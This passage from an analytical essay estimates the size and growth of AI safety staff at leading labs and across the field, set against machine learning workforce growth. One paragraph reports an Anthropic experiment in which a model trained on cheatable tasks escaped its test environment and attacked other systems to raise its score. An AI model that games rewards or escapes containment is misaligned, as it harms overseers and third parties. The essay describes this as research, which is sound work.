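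Counts based on skills can still be too broad. Researchers at interface and CEPS searched 71.6 million European job postings from May 2023 to April 2024 for 251 AI skills, and about 620,000 postings listed at least one. Almost two thirds of these were outside computing and information technology. About a third of the 620,000 listed only basic skills, such as using AI tools at work, and only about a fifth listed the advanced skills of tier 2. Demand rose over the 12 months, but a single year is too short to show a trend.

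The problem is worse when people describe their own skills. *AI workforce*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that AI literacy skills on LinkedIn, such as using ChatGPT, grew by 600% in a year. In the United Arab Emirates, the number of LinkedIn members who listed AI skills rose 80-fold between 2016 and 2025, or about 63% a year, according to interface. Much of that growth must come from people who have started using AI tools or who list AI skills because employers value them. LinkedIn's narrower measure, "AI engineering talent", covers 1.98% of members in Israel, 1.64% in Singapore and 1.45% in Luxembourg.

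The growth figure that covers most of the past decade is much lower. The EU's AI workforce doubled between 2016 and 2023, according to interface, or grew about 10% a year. Element AI's count of conference authors grew at a similar rate, 11% a year, between 2015 and 2018, though the interface figure covers one region and many more kinds of worker. The interface figure also ends just as ChatGPT was drawing new money and people into the field, so growth since then could easily have been faster.

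## What share of staff at the leading AI companies works on safety?

Most people who build AI systems never work on the most capable ones, which come from a handful of companies. The share of staff at those companies who work on safety may therefore matter more than the worldwide share. It is also simpler to interpret, because safety staff and total staff are counted at the same companies, whereas calculating the worldwide share means dividing a worldwide list of safety researchers by a figure from a national labour survey.

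Safety researchers inside a company can also do things that outsiders can't, such as changing how it trains a model. Rohin Shah leads work at Google DeepMind on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, he argued that putting safety work into practice amid a leading company's competing constraints is a bigger challenge than figuring out what work to do.

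The best figures come from OpenAI in August 2022, when about a fifth of its researchers, or a tenth of all its employees, worked on alignment. Later figures, and those for other companies, are much less reliable.

### OpenAI in August 2022

Jacob Hilton (2022), in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, divided the company's researchers into about 100 working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. (He is not the Hilton who made the estimate for 80,000 Hours.) Researchers were around half of the organisation, so it had about 290 people in total. The share depends on which groups one compares:

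| Safety staff | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 alignment researchers | 130 alignment and capabilities researchers | 23% |
| 30 alignment researchers | All 145 researchers | 21% |
| 45 alignment and policy researchers | All 145 researchers | 31% |
| 30 alignment researchers | About 290 employees | 10% |

The 31% figure is too high under a narrow definition of safety, because only one team within policy research focused on existential risk. The 10% figure is researchers as a share of all employees, including lawyers and office staff.

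Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post, and its chief executive and chief technology officer both reviewed a draft. He called the categories loose because researchers on different teams often worked together. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had recently started to spend half his time on safety, so a careful count would include him as half a full-time employee. In March 2026, Hilton added a warning that many of the post's claims no longer hold, so his figures are evidence for 2022 only.

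In the same year, McAleese estimated from outside the company that OpenAI had 20 technical safety researchers (range 5 to 50) and 10 non-technical ones (range 1 to 20). Both estimates are a third below the insider's figures, though the ranges include them.

OpenAI's alignment group had grown since the end of 2020, when several employees left to found Anthropic. Its main alignment team had seven members then, not counting interpretability researchers. That figure isn't directly comparable with the later 30, which includes all of the company's alignment researchers. Interpretability research mostly stopped at OpenAI after Chris Olah, who had led it, left to co-found Anthropic. Moves like his between companies don't change the number of safety researchers in the whole field.

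### The departures of 2024

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in early 2024, and the company reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information. In May, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, resigned within hours of each other (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had worked on controlling AI more capable than all humans combined.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including cofounder John Schulman. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 of them remained. Some later accounts say more than half left, but his numbers give a loss of about 47%.

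Kokotajlo was counting departures from a group, and he didn't say how many replacements OpenAI had hired. If it had hired ten, for example, it would have had 26 people working on AGI safety. He had also left the company four months earlier, although he still had friends there. OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, but Goldman quotes no headcount from the company.

When a company closes a safety team, it is unclear how many people stop working on safety. Some members of OpenAI's superalignment team moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. In October, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team and, according to Fortune (2024), distributed the staff among other teams. Someone who changes teams might do as much safety work as before or almost none.

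Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in October 2024. To keep alignment researchers at 10% of its staff, as in 2022, it would have needed about 170 of them. Kokotajlo's 16 leaves out new hires and people who worked on the safety of current models, but new hires alone are unlikely to make up the difference of more than 150 people. The share of OpenAI's staff working on long-term safety almost certainly fell between 2022 and 2024.

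The share of OpenAI's researchers who worked on safety may have fallen less than the share of its whole staff. Kokotajlo described a company turning towards products and commerce, and hiring salespeople lowers the safety share of all staff without changing the share among researchers. Nobody has published the 2024 count of OpenAI's capabilities researchers needed to check this.

### McAleese's estimates for 2022 and 2025

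McAleese estimated technical safety FTEs at all three leading companies in both of his counts:

| Company | 2022 estimate | 2022 range | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | | 85 |

All three 2025 estimates lie within the 2022 ranges, although Anthropic's is at the top of its range. Each company's safety staff may therefore have stayed the same size. The table also implies that the three companies' combined share of the technical safety field fell from a fifth to about a seventh, because McAleese's total for the field more than doubled. That fall may not be real, since new non-profits may have been easier for him to find than new staff inside large companies.

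Readers of the 2025 analysis thought the company figures were too low. One was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few people, and another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40. McAleese, who had inferred the numbers from the companies' published research, agreed that he might be underestimating companies that had grown so fast. He added that many employees might work on safety part of the time, which could add up to many full-time equivalents.

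The method depends on publications, so OpenAI's entry could have fallen from 20 to 15 because people left, because those who stayed published less, or because McAleese judged the papers differently.

Anthropic is also missing from the 2025 list of non-technical organisations, which gives OpenAI and Google DeepMind ten FTEs each. After a reader asked why the list didn't cover more of the leading companies, McAleese said he would add some.

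### The size of Google DeepMind's safety team

Google DeepMind's AGI safety team has disclosed enough about its size to check McAleese's figures. In August 2024, its leaders reported that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. A reader asked how many people that meant and was told that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the team's boundary. That range excluded people working on the safety of current models.

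Working backwards gives the team's size at the start of 2023:

size at start of 2023 = size in August 2024 / (1.39 × 1.37)

The result is 16 people if the team had 30 in August 2024, and 26 if it had 50. McAleese's estimate of 20 for 2022 falls within this range. His estimate of 30 for September 2025 is harder to believe, because it equals the lowest figure for a year earlier, when the team was growing fast. The reader's suggestion of 40 or more seems more likely.

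Two years later, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) described the team's research in detail but gave no headcount. The team was still recruiting in San Francisco and London that month, according to *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026). Even an exact headcount would now be less useful than in 2024. This team used to do much of the company's work on severe risks from its most advanced models, but Shah and Farquhar report that the work has since spread across a huge number of teams at Google.

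### Shares at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025

A rough comparison for 2025 suggests that 2% of Anthropic's staff and 0.5% of Google DeepMind's worked on technical safety research. It divides McAleese's estimates of safety researchers by company totals from a study of IT consultancies by Schons and colleagues, who counted 2,000 people at Anthropic and 6,500 at Google DeepMind. They collected their data that summer, shortly before McAleese published his count.

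Both shares are probably too low. If Google DeepMind had 50 safety researchers instead of 30, its share would be 0.8% instead of 0.5%. The choice of denominator makes a much larger difference. The study's language models classified 1,285 to 1,803 of the company's staff as machine learning experts, and 30 safety researchers would be about 2% of that group. The study's final estimate was 237 experts, which would make the share 13%.

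The 10% figure for OpenAI in 2022 comes from an insider who knew which team people were on, while the 2025 figures come from an outsider who read their papers, so comparing them doesn't show that the industry cut its safety staff by four fifths or more. McAleese's own estimate of 20 for OpenAI in 2022 gives 7%, so the change of method explains only part of the difference. The rest could come from the companies' different sizes or from growth in other departments.

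There are no matching figures for OpenAI's safety staff and total staff in 2025. One reader of McAleese's analysis put the total at about 3,000 employees but gave no date. The company is growing so quickly that a total from the wrong year could be off by hundreds of people.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers in 2026

The largest reported move of staff towards safety in 2026 was mostly a temporary move towards computer security. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its security team had started the effort in early April because the company's exposure to attacks was growing faster than its defences.

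The engineers and their colleagues cut the number of accounts with permanent access to the models, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and retired old infrastructure. This work makes it harder for someone to steal a model or for a model to break out of the company's systems. It doesn't change what the model tries to do, which is the subject of alignment research. Anthropic treats the two as separate areas. Security covers the theft, sabotage and manipulation of models, while alignment means ensuring that models don't cause harm on their own. Reliability and privacy have even less to do with catastrophic risk.

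The move was also temporary. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says the company seconded the engineers at the end of August, which makes the move look like a response to security incidents in July, but most of the teams had already met their criteria by the end of August.

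If all 150 engineers spent three months on this work, it amounted to about 38 FTEs over the year. That is close to McAleese's figure of 40 for Anthropic's technical safety research, but the two figures cover different work, and adding them would make the company's alignment effort look twice as large as it was.

Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security. They are more relevant to the safety share because they left capabilities research, but Anthropic doesn't say how many moved or how many went back.

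The OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news from July, reports that Anthropic was also hiring 32 safety and security specialists to stop people from using its models for purposes such as nuclear weapons development and fraud. These positions are vacancies, and preventing misuse is different from alignment.

### Is training a model to behave well safety work?

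Much of the work of making a model safe also makes it a better product. In 2022, OpenAI's alignment research included InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow people's instructions. Customers want a model that does what they ask, so a company would pay for this research even if nobody there worried about catastrophe. But Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers developed some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or helping people make biological weapons.

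Jacob Hilton distinguished between practical alignment, which dealt with the models OpenAI was selling, and scalable alignment, which sought ways to align models too capable for people to supervise. His count of 30 alignment researchers apparently includes both. He also named seven teams whose work seemed useful for reducing existential risk, including security, reinforcement learning, and the team that collected data from people. Counting everyone on those teams would give a number much larger than 30.

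In 2024, one Google DeepMind team trained the Gemini models to be safe, while a separate AGI safety team mostly stayed out of that work. A member of the AGI safety team argued that most of the work of making current models safe has little relevance to problems such as misalignment, and guessed that focusing on it would make the team's research about ten times slower.

By 2026, the AGI safety team had changed its approach. It now has a group that looks for ways to align current Gemini models and works with the product teams to put those methods into use. Shah and Farquhar think the models that will greatly accelerate AI research will probably be similar enough to today's for the same methods to work. They also want to be ready in case such models arrive soon. If they are right that the methods will carry over, some of the engineers the 2024 count left out were already doing relevant work.

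An experiment at Anthropic supports a broader count of safety staff. Researchers there deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other computer systems to get a high score. The company's released models, which were trained with better controls, didn't behave as badly in the same simulations. Anthropic concluded that extensive cheating during training can lead a model to take harmful actions in pursuit of its task.

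An engineer who finds and repairs faulty training tasks may be preventing misalignment, even if their job title has nothing to do with safety. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month so that the people responsible could test and fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks. Counting only alignment researchers would leave out this work, but counting everyone who took part would include many people who normally make models more capable.

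The same difficulty arises after training. Anthropic's Safeguards organisation builds the infrastructure for releasing models, adds safety mechanisms and maintains the rules for users. The same department may include a programmer who builds a filter against weapons instructions, which is safety work on most definitions, and another who keeps the same system running for ordinary customers, which probably isn't.

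Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 40 study how to control future AI and another 60 train current models to behave well. Its safety share is 4% if only the first group counts and 10% if both do.

### What the companies don't publish

A useful headcount would list the full-time-equivalent staff in alignment, safeguards, security and capabilities research on the same date each year. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published long accounts of their safety work in the summer of 2026 without giving those numbers. Even employees may not know them. In early 2025, someone answering questions about vacancies on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team said there was more capabilities research than safety research, but they didn't know the ratio and couldn't easily find out.

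Even less information is available about other developers. McAleese's 2025 list gives Meta five FTEs, in a group formed that year to work on the alignment and safety of superintelligent AI. His 2022 list had no entry for Meta, so we can't tell from the two lists whether its safety staff grew. Neither of his 2025 lists has an entry for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. One reader mentioned xAI among the companies with safety or governance teams, but thought its effort was smaller than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

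The 2025 lists also omit every large Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies must employ people who stop their models from producing content that Chinese law forbids, and some of those people may also work on catastrophic risks. Without a headcount or job descriptions, there is no way to tell whether the safety share is higher or lower at Chinese companies than at American ones.

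## Did the safety share rise between 2015 and 2025?

Technical safety researchers probably became a larger share of the machine learning workforce, but that depends on how many there were in 2015. If there were about 30, which fits the evidence best, their number has since grown faster than almost every measure of machine learning. If there were 100, it has grown more slowly than NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. Nobody has counted both safety researchers and the wider workforce with one method in both years, so any answer has to come from comparing growth rates.

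### The published ratios

In 2022, Todd compared about 100 technical safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working on capabilities, a ratio of about 1 to 1,000. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave figures of 300 and 100,000, or roughly 1 to 300. Taken at face value, these figures would imply that the safety share tripled in a year.

Only the safety count had changed. Aschenbrenner's figure of 300 matches McAleese's rounded count for September 2022, and Aschenbrenner thought it plausible if one counted generously. Todd's ratio for 2022 had already tripled in the same way when he raised his estimate of the number of safety researchers from 100 to 300.

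Neither source had counted the 100,000 machine learning researchers. Aschenbrenner supported the figure with an attendance of 30,000 at ICML in 2021, but ICML's own figure for that year is 8,863. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total attendance of 101,120 at major AI conferences in 2025, but this is weak support for the 100,000 because it counts a person who went to three conferences three times.

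McAleese objected to Todd's figure of 100,000 because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. He still thought that safety researchers were almost certainly the smaller group. His definition changes the trend only if the fraction of machine learning researchers who advance the state of the art has changed. That fraction could have fallen if most of the people who joined the field after 2015 apply existing methods.

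### How mixed definitions create a trend

Dividing Todd's 30 safety researchers in 2017 by the 22,000 specialists with PhDs that Element AI found on LinkedIn in early 2018 gives a safety share of 0.14%. Dividing McAleese's 604 technical FTEs in 2025 by the 519,000 American AI developers that Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated for March 2026 gives 0.12%. The share seems to have fallen by about 15%.

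This apparent fall is meaningless because the two workforce estimates count different groups. Element AI searched worldwide for people with a PhD, while the later estimate covers one country and includes anyone who helps to build AI systems. Replacing Element AI's 22,000 with another 2018 figure, Diffbot's 720,325 people with machine learning skills, gives an early share of 0.004%, and the share then seems to have risen 28-fold. Both calculations use published numbers from suitable years.

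### The break-even test

Because only growth rates decide whether the safety share rose, the test needs no figure for the total size of the machine learning workforce.

The table shows how fast technical safety research must have grown to reach 604 FTEs in 2025 from three possible starting points.

| Technical safety researchers in 2015 | Growth by 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20.1 times | 35% |
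| 50 | 12.1 times | 28% |
| 100 | 6.0 times | 20% |

The safety share rose if the machine learning workforce grew more slowly than these rates and fell if it grew faster. From a base of 50, for example, the break-even rate is 28% a year. Using McAleese's other total of 620 raises each rate by less than half a percentage point.

Of the three starting points, 30 best fits the budgets and staff numbers of the time.

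### Growth at the main conferences

NeurIPS has the longest attendance series. Attendance grew from 3,852 in 2015 to about 26,382 in 2025, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). That is a 6.8-fold increase, or 21% a year. (The separate figures for each site and for online attendance add up to about 27,300, but using that total hardly changes the growth rate.) Measured by NeurIPS attendance, the safety share rose if there were fewer than about 88 technical safety researchers in 2015.

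As with ICML, the result depends on the years chosen. Attendance grew only 16% in the five years after the 2020 online meeting, which drew 22,823 people.

Submissions grew faster than attendance. Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, lists 1,838 submissions to NeurIPS in 2015. The conference received 21,575 in 2025, so submissions grew by 28% a year, the same rate as at ICML. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) lists 407 accepted NeurIPS papers in 2015. The conference accepted 5,290 in 2025, an increase of 29% a year.

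Paper counts would overstate the growth in people if each person now wrote more papers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which is now about as important in machine learning as NeurIPS and ICML. Submissions grew 23.9-fold between the 2017 and 2025 conferences, while the number of different authors, identified by name, grew 25-fold.

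Two changes had almost cancelled out. The average author appeared on 37% more submissions than in 2017, but the average submission had 44% more authors. The number of papers is

papers = authors × submissions per author / authors per submission

so papers grew by a factor of 25.0 × 1.37 / 1.44, or about 24. At ICLR, at least, the growth in papers is a good guide to the growth in named authors. Larger teams offset the rise in each person's output, so there is less reason to think that paper counts overstate the growth in people.

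A 25-fold rise in eight years is about 50% a year, faster than safety research grew from any of the three starting points. Even from Todd's 30 in 2017, technical safety research grew only 20-fold by 2025. But ICLR was new and small at first. It accepted 31 papers in 2015, when NeurIPS accepted 407, and by 2025 it drew 11,040 people, more than ICML. Researchers who had published at NeurIPS for years count as new authors in this series when they begin submitting to ICLR as well.

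Adding several conferences together removes much of this effect. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts the papers at five leading conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The total grew from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, or 26% a year. This rate is still a little too high because one of the five, IJCAI, did not meet in 2014, so the 2014 total covers only four conferences.

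### Authors on arXiv

Li and colleagues also counted the authors of computer science papers on arXiv and compared the averages for 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. They report growth in log points, which can be added and subtracted in a way that percentages can't. The number of computer science authors grew by 20.5 log points a year, and the number of authors in eight AI-related categories grew by 9.1 log points a year more. The sum is 29.5, and

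growth a year = e^0.295 − 1 = 34%

If that pace held between 2015 and 2025, the number of AI authors grew 19-fold. Safety research grew 20-fold if it started from a base of 30, but well under 19-fold if the base was 50 or 100.

Some of these authors contributed little to their papers. Counting only first authors, who usually do most of the work, lowers the growth rate to about 32% a year, so minor contributors explain little of the growth.

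The spread of arXiv itself explains more. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of computer science papers posted to arXiv each year grew 12.3-fold, while the number in journals and conference proceedings only doubled. Over the same years, the share of formally published authors who also had an arXiv paper rose by 25 percentage points. About three quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper to arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published research.

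Many newcomers to machine learning came from other subjects. The yearly number who had published only outside computer science grew 20-fold between 2010 and 2024, compared with 7-fold for those who had already published in it. Of the 26,104 newcomers from outside computer science in 2024, 40% came from the life sciences and medicine and 35% from engineering. A biologist who uses a neural network to sort cell images may post the result under machine learning, but few people would call her a machine learning researcher.

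Turnover among authors is also high. More than half of those who posted a computer science paper in 2021 posted none in 2025, and about two thirds of those who posted one in 2025 had posted their first after 2021. McAleese's count is closer to a list of people currently employed in AI safety, so the two series measure different kinds of involvement. For these reasons, 34% is best treated as an upper limit on the growth of machine learning research.

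### Publications, PhDs and jobs

Broader measures grew much more slowly. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an increase of about 9% a year. The number of people with formally published papers in computer science grew by about 7% a year, based on Li and colleagues' figures for 2010–2012 and 2021–2023.

The growth rates for all AI publications (9%) and for the leading conferences (26%) differ partly because they cover different researchers. Journals published 63% of the 2024 AI papers with a known venue type, and many of those papers have little to do with the methods behind today's leading systems. The leading conferences are closer to that work, but they also grew by attracting people who used to publish elsewhere. The number of machine learning researchers probably grew at a rate between the two.

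The other measures of people grew at rates near the bottom of this range. Element AI's count of conference authors rose 11% a year, and the EU's AI workforce grew about 10% a year. The number of new American PhDs in fields relevant to AI software grew by only 2.9% a year, but it measures yearly intake rather than the size of the workforce.

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita give no figure for job postings in 2015, so the comparison has to work backwards from the 331,445 postings in 2025. If safety research grew 20-fold, postings grew more slowly only if there were more than about 16,500 of them in 2015. If safety research grew 6-fold, that threshold rises to about 55,000. Postings averaged roughly 84,000 a year from 2010 to 2024 but were rarer in the early years, so they could have grown either more slowly or faster than safety research.

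### Verdicts for technical research

The table compares the growth of each series with that of technical safety research from the three starting points. "Level" means the two growth rates are within one percentage point of each other. Where a series covers only some of the years, the verdict depends on the assumption that it grew at the same rate in the others.

| Series | Years | Growth a year | Share from 30 | Share from 50 | Share from 100 |
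|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors submitting to ICLR | 2017–2025 | 50% | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| AI authors on arXiv | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | 34% | Level | Fell | Fell |
| Author names at NeurIPS | 2019–2022 | 31% | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 2015–2025 | 29% | Rose | Level | Fell |
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS | 2015–2025 | 28% | Rose | Level | Fell |
| Papers submitted to ICML | 2015–2025 | 28% | Rose | Level | Fell |
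| Papers at five conferences | 2014–2024 | 26% | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Attendance at NeurIPS | 2015–2025 | 21% | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Attendance at ICML | 2017–2025 | 16% | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Authors at 21 conferences | 2015–2018 | 11% | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| AI workforce in the EU | 2016–2023 | 10% | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| AI publications | 2013–2024 | 9% | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Authors of formal computer science papers | 2010–12 to 2021–23 | 7% | Rose | Rose | Rose |
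| New US PhDs in AI software fields | 2015–2022 | 3% | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| US postings for AI developers | No figure for 2015 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

With a base of 30, the safety share fell only relative to ICLR, which is the least suitable series in the table because it grew from a small conference. The size of the increase is much less certain than its direction. The share nearly tripled relative to NeurIPS attendance (20.1 / 6.8) but rose by only about 70% relative to NeurIPS submissions (20.1 / 11.7).

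A more serious worry is that the 604 may include people whom nobody would have counted as safety researchers in 2015. The number of safety researchers would have had to grow from 30 to about 350 to keep pace with submissions to NeurIPS. The share therefore still rose by that measure, even if two fifths of the 604 were counted only because McAleese defines safety research more broadly.

If there were 50 technical safety researchers in 2015, their share rose by the broad measures of the machine learning workforce and stayed level relative to the number of papers at NeurIPS and ICML. If there were 100, their share fell by almost every measure based on the leading conferences.

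### What happened after 2022?

McAleese made his counts in September 2022 and September 2025, so the figures for this period don't rely on recollections of 2015. The table shows them alongside the machine learning series that cover about the same years. The 2022 submission figures come from Paper Copilot.

| Group | Start | End | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 277 | 604 | 30% |
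| Governance and other non-technical work | 86 | 500 | 80% |
| Both together | 363 | 1,104 | 45% |
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS | 10,411 | 21,575 | 27% |
| Papers accepted at NeurIPS | 2,674 | 5,290 | 26% |
| Attendance at NeurIPS | 15,390 | 26,382 | 20% |
| Computer science authors on arXiv (from 2021) | 155,620 | 308,583 | 19% |
| Attendance at ICML | 7,103 | More than 8,000 | About 4% |

In McAleese's rounded totals, technical safety grew from 300 to 600, or 26% a year, and the whole AI safety field grew from 400 to 1,100, or 40% a year. Rounding alone can therefore change whether technical safety appears to have grown faster or slower than NeurIPS submissions.

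McAleese also changed his methods between 2022 and 2025. His 2025 list mostly omits independent researchers, students and trainees, and leaving out the 80 he counted in 2022 raises the growth in technical researchers to 45% a year. But he also added groups that already existed in 2022. If about 120 of the 604 people on the 2025 list were at groups he had overlooked, growth was only 20% a year, the same as the growth in NeurIPS attendance.

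Extending McAleese's old trend line to 2025 gives 484 technical FTEs, but he counted 604. Either the field grew faster after 2022, or he found people he had previously missed. The technical share probably held steady or rose a little from 2022 to 2025, but the evidence doesn't support a more definite conclusion.

### Is capabilities research growing by 30–40% a year?

A commenter on McAleese's 2025 analysis thought that safety was growing more slowly than capabilities research. McAleese had fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to technical safety since 2010. The commenter estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, because OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 and the number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years.

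OpenAI's staff grew 78% a year over four years, but only about a third of them were capabilities researchers in 2022. Many of the researchers OpenAI hired must also have already been doing machine learning at universities and other companies. A fall in the safety share at OpenAI therefore doesn't mean that the share fell worldwide.

A number of papers that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year, which is faster than nearly every available series. The total number of AI publications took about eight years to double. Papers at the five leading conferences took three years, and AI papers on arXiv took about two and a half. Only submissions to ICLR doubled in less than two years. For the leading conferences, 26–28% is a more accurate annual growth rate than 30–40%.

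The commenter's 21% figure for safety is also too low, because it comes from McAleese's constant-size model, which underestimates growth. From a base of 30, technical safety grew by 35% a year. That is in the middle of the commenter's range for capabilities, which is itself probably too high.

### Governance, and both groups together

In McAleese's counts, non-technical FTEs rose almost sixfold between 2022 and 2025, while technical FTEs roughly doubled. This contradicts the commenter's view that governance had grown more slowly than technical safety, even in the last three years. McAleese gives a growth rate of about 30% a year for non-technical work since 2010, but he also says that a straight line fits the data well. If growth is linear, the field adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling and a single rate doesn't describe it.

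Some of the sixfold rise comes from counting people more broadly. For example, McAleese's figure for the Leverhulme Centre rose from 4 to 25, which a member of its staff thought far too high. The rise also includes real growth, such as the 85 FTEs at the three government bodies on the 2025 list, none of which existed in September 2022.

The conclusion for 2022 to 2025 holds even if much of the increase came from broader counting. If half of the 500 people were included only because McAleese looked more widely, governance still grew by 43% a year, much faster than every machine learning series for the period. Its growth would fall to that of NeurIPS submissions only if nearly two thirds of the 500 were excluded.

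Nobody counted governance workers in 2015, so their growth over the whole decade is hard to estimate. If there were 20 in the world, a few more than the staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, the number grew 25-fold by 2025, or 38% a year.

For each group, the table gives the largest 2015 headcount at which its ratio to machine learning would have risen by 2025. If the true headcount was higher, the ratio fell. This avoids having to choose a starting figure for 2015.

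| Group | Machine learning grew 10% a year | As fast as NeurIPS attendance (21%) | As fast as NeurIPS submissions (28%) | As fast as AI authors on arXiv (34%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 232 | 88 | 51 | 31 |
| Governance | 192 | 73 | 42 | 26 |
| Both together | 425 | 161 | 94 | 57 |

Technical safety probably had 30 researchers in 2015, which is just below the strictest limit and well below the others, so its ratio probably rose. The ratio for governance very probably rose too. Even measured against NeurIPS submissions, it fell only if more than 42 people already worked on governance in 2015, and it is hard to see where that many would have worked.

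The evidence for a rise is strongest when technical researchers and governance workers are counted together. Wiblin thought that fewer than 100 people worked directly on AI safety in about 2017, when the field was already larger than in 2015. The combined number in 2015 was therefore very probably below 94, which means the safety share rose relative to every group in the table except perhaps arXiv authors. If there were 30 technical researchers and 20 governance workers in 2015, the share rose relative to arXiv authors too, but only by about 15%.

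## When does the ratio matter, and when does the absolute number?

The safety share probably rose between 2015 and 2025, but how much that matters depends on the question. People use the same headcounts to make two different arguments. The neglectedness argument is about how much one more safety researcher would add, which hardly depends on the size of the machine learning field. The race argument is about whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research, which depends on the ratio.

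### What one more person adds

McAleese made his 2022 count because he thought extra work in an area is worth more when the area is more neglected. The first people to enter a field can take the most promising problems, and later arrivals have to choose from the rest. A common way to express this is to assume logarithmic returns:

value of the field's work = k × ln S

One more safety researcher adds about k / S, where S is the number of safety researchers and k is a constant. The next researcher adds k / 300 when there are 300 and half as much, k / 600, when there are 600. The number of machine learning workers, M, isn't in the formula, so doubling M doesn't change this result.

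Under this assumption, growing from 300 to 600 researchers adds as much value as growing from 600 to 1,200, although the second step takes twice as many people.

Hilton thought raising his estimate from 300 to 400 people hardly mattered for decisions, because the field was highly neglected either way. If returns are logarithmic, the revision makes an extra person worth a quarter less. His 90% interval of 200 to 1,000 matters more, because an extra person is worth five times as much at the low end as at the high end. Someone choosing between AI safety and another cause would also need to know the scale factor k for both, which can't be worked out from headcounts.

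Returns may not be logarithmic in a very small field. The twentieth person can add more than the tenth if 20 people are enough to review each other's work and ten aren't.

### Keeping pace with capabilities

In the race argument, safety researchers must solve certain problems before capabilities researchers build systems that are dangerous without the solutions. Suppose the safety problems take A researcher-years to solve and the dangerous systems take B researcher-years to build. At constant staffing, safety takes A / S years and capabilities take B / M years, so safety finishes first if

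S / M > A / B

With the table's invented values of 6,000 researcher-years for A and 450,000 for B, safety work finishes first only if its share is above 1.33%.

| S | M | Safety share | Value of one more safety researcher | Years to solve the safety problems | Years to build dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30,000 | 1% | k / 300 | 20 | 15 |
| 600 | 30,000 | 2% | k / 600 | 10 | 15 |
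| 600 | 60,000 | 1% | k / 600 | 10 | 7.5 |

Doubling the safety field to 600 researchers gets the work done in time, unless the machine learning workforce doubles too. Nobody knows the real values of A and B, so a share of 1% is not reassuring or alarming in itself, but a rising share is an improvement whatever the threshold.

The ratio matters less for safety work that many companies can reuse. If one research group finds a reliable way to detect deception in any model, every company can adopt it, and the group doesn't have to grow as the number of companies does. The ratio matters more for testing, because evaluators have to repeat much of it for each new model, so their number may need to grow with the industry.

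The two arguments can still lead to the same career advice. If the outcome depends on the logarithm of the ratio, then

ln(S / M) = ln S − ln M

One more safety researcher still adds 1 / S, while one fewer capabilities researcher adds 1 / M. With 600 people in safety and 60,000 in machine learning, adding one safety researcher has the same effect as removing 100 capabilities researchers. Nearly all the good from switching from capabilities to safety therefore comes from joining safety. This applies to an average researcher, but a leading one at a top company could make much more difference by leaving capabilities.

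### Could a few thousand people be enough?

A reader of Hilton's 2023 post asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 people to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in October 2025 that a few thousand FTEs seemed like the minimum. He had compared AI safety with four fairly recent technical projects that each focused on a specific challenge:

| Project | Researchers and engineers | Wider workforce |
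|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, 2020 | About 2,000 | About 3,000 more in manufacturing and logistics |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | About 3,000 | Not given |
| ITER fusion experiment, since 2006 | About 2,000 | About 5,000 in total |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider, since 1994 | About 3,000 on site | About 15,000 collaborators |

McAleese got these figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough. He also gave two extreme cases to show how much the choice of project matters. The Apollo programme took about 400,000 people, and Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone.

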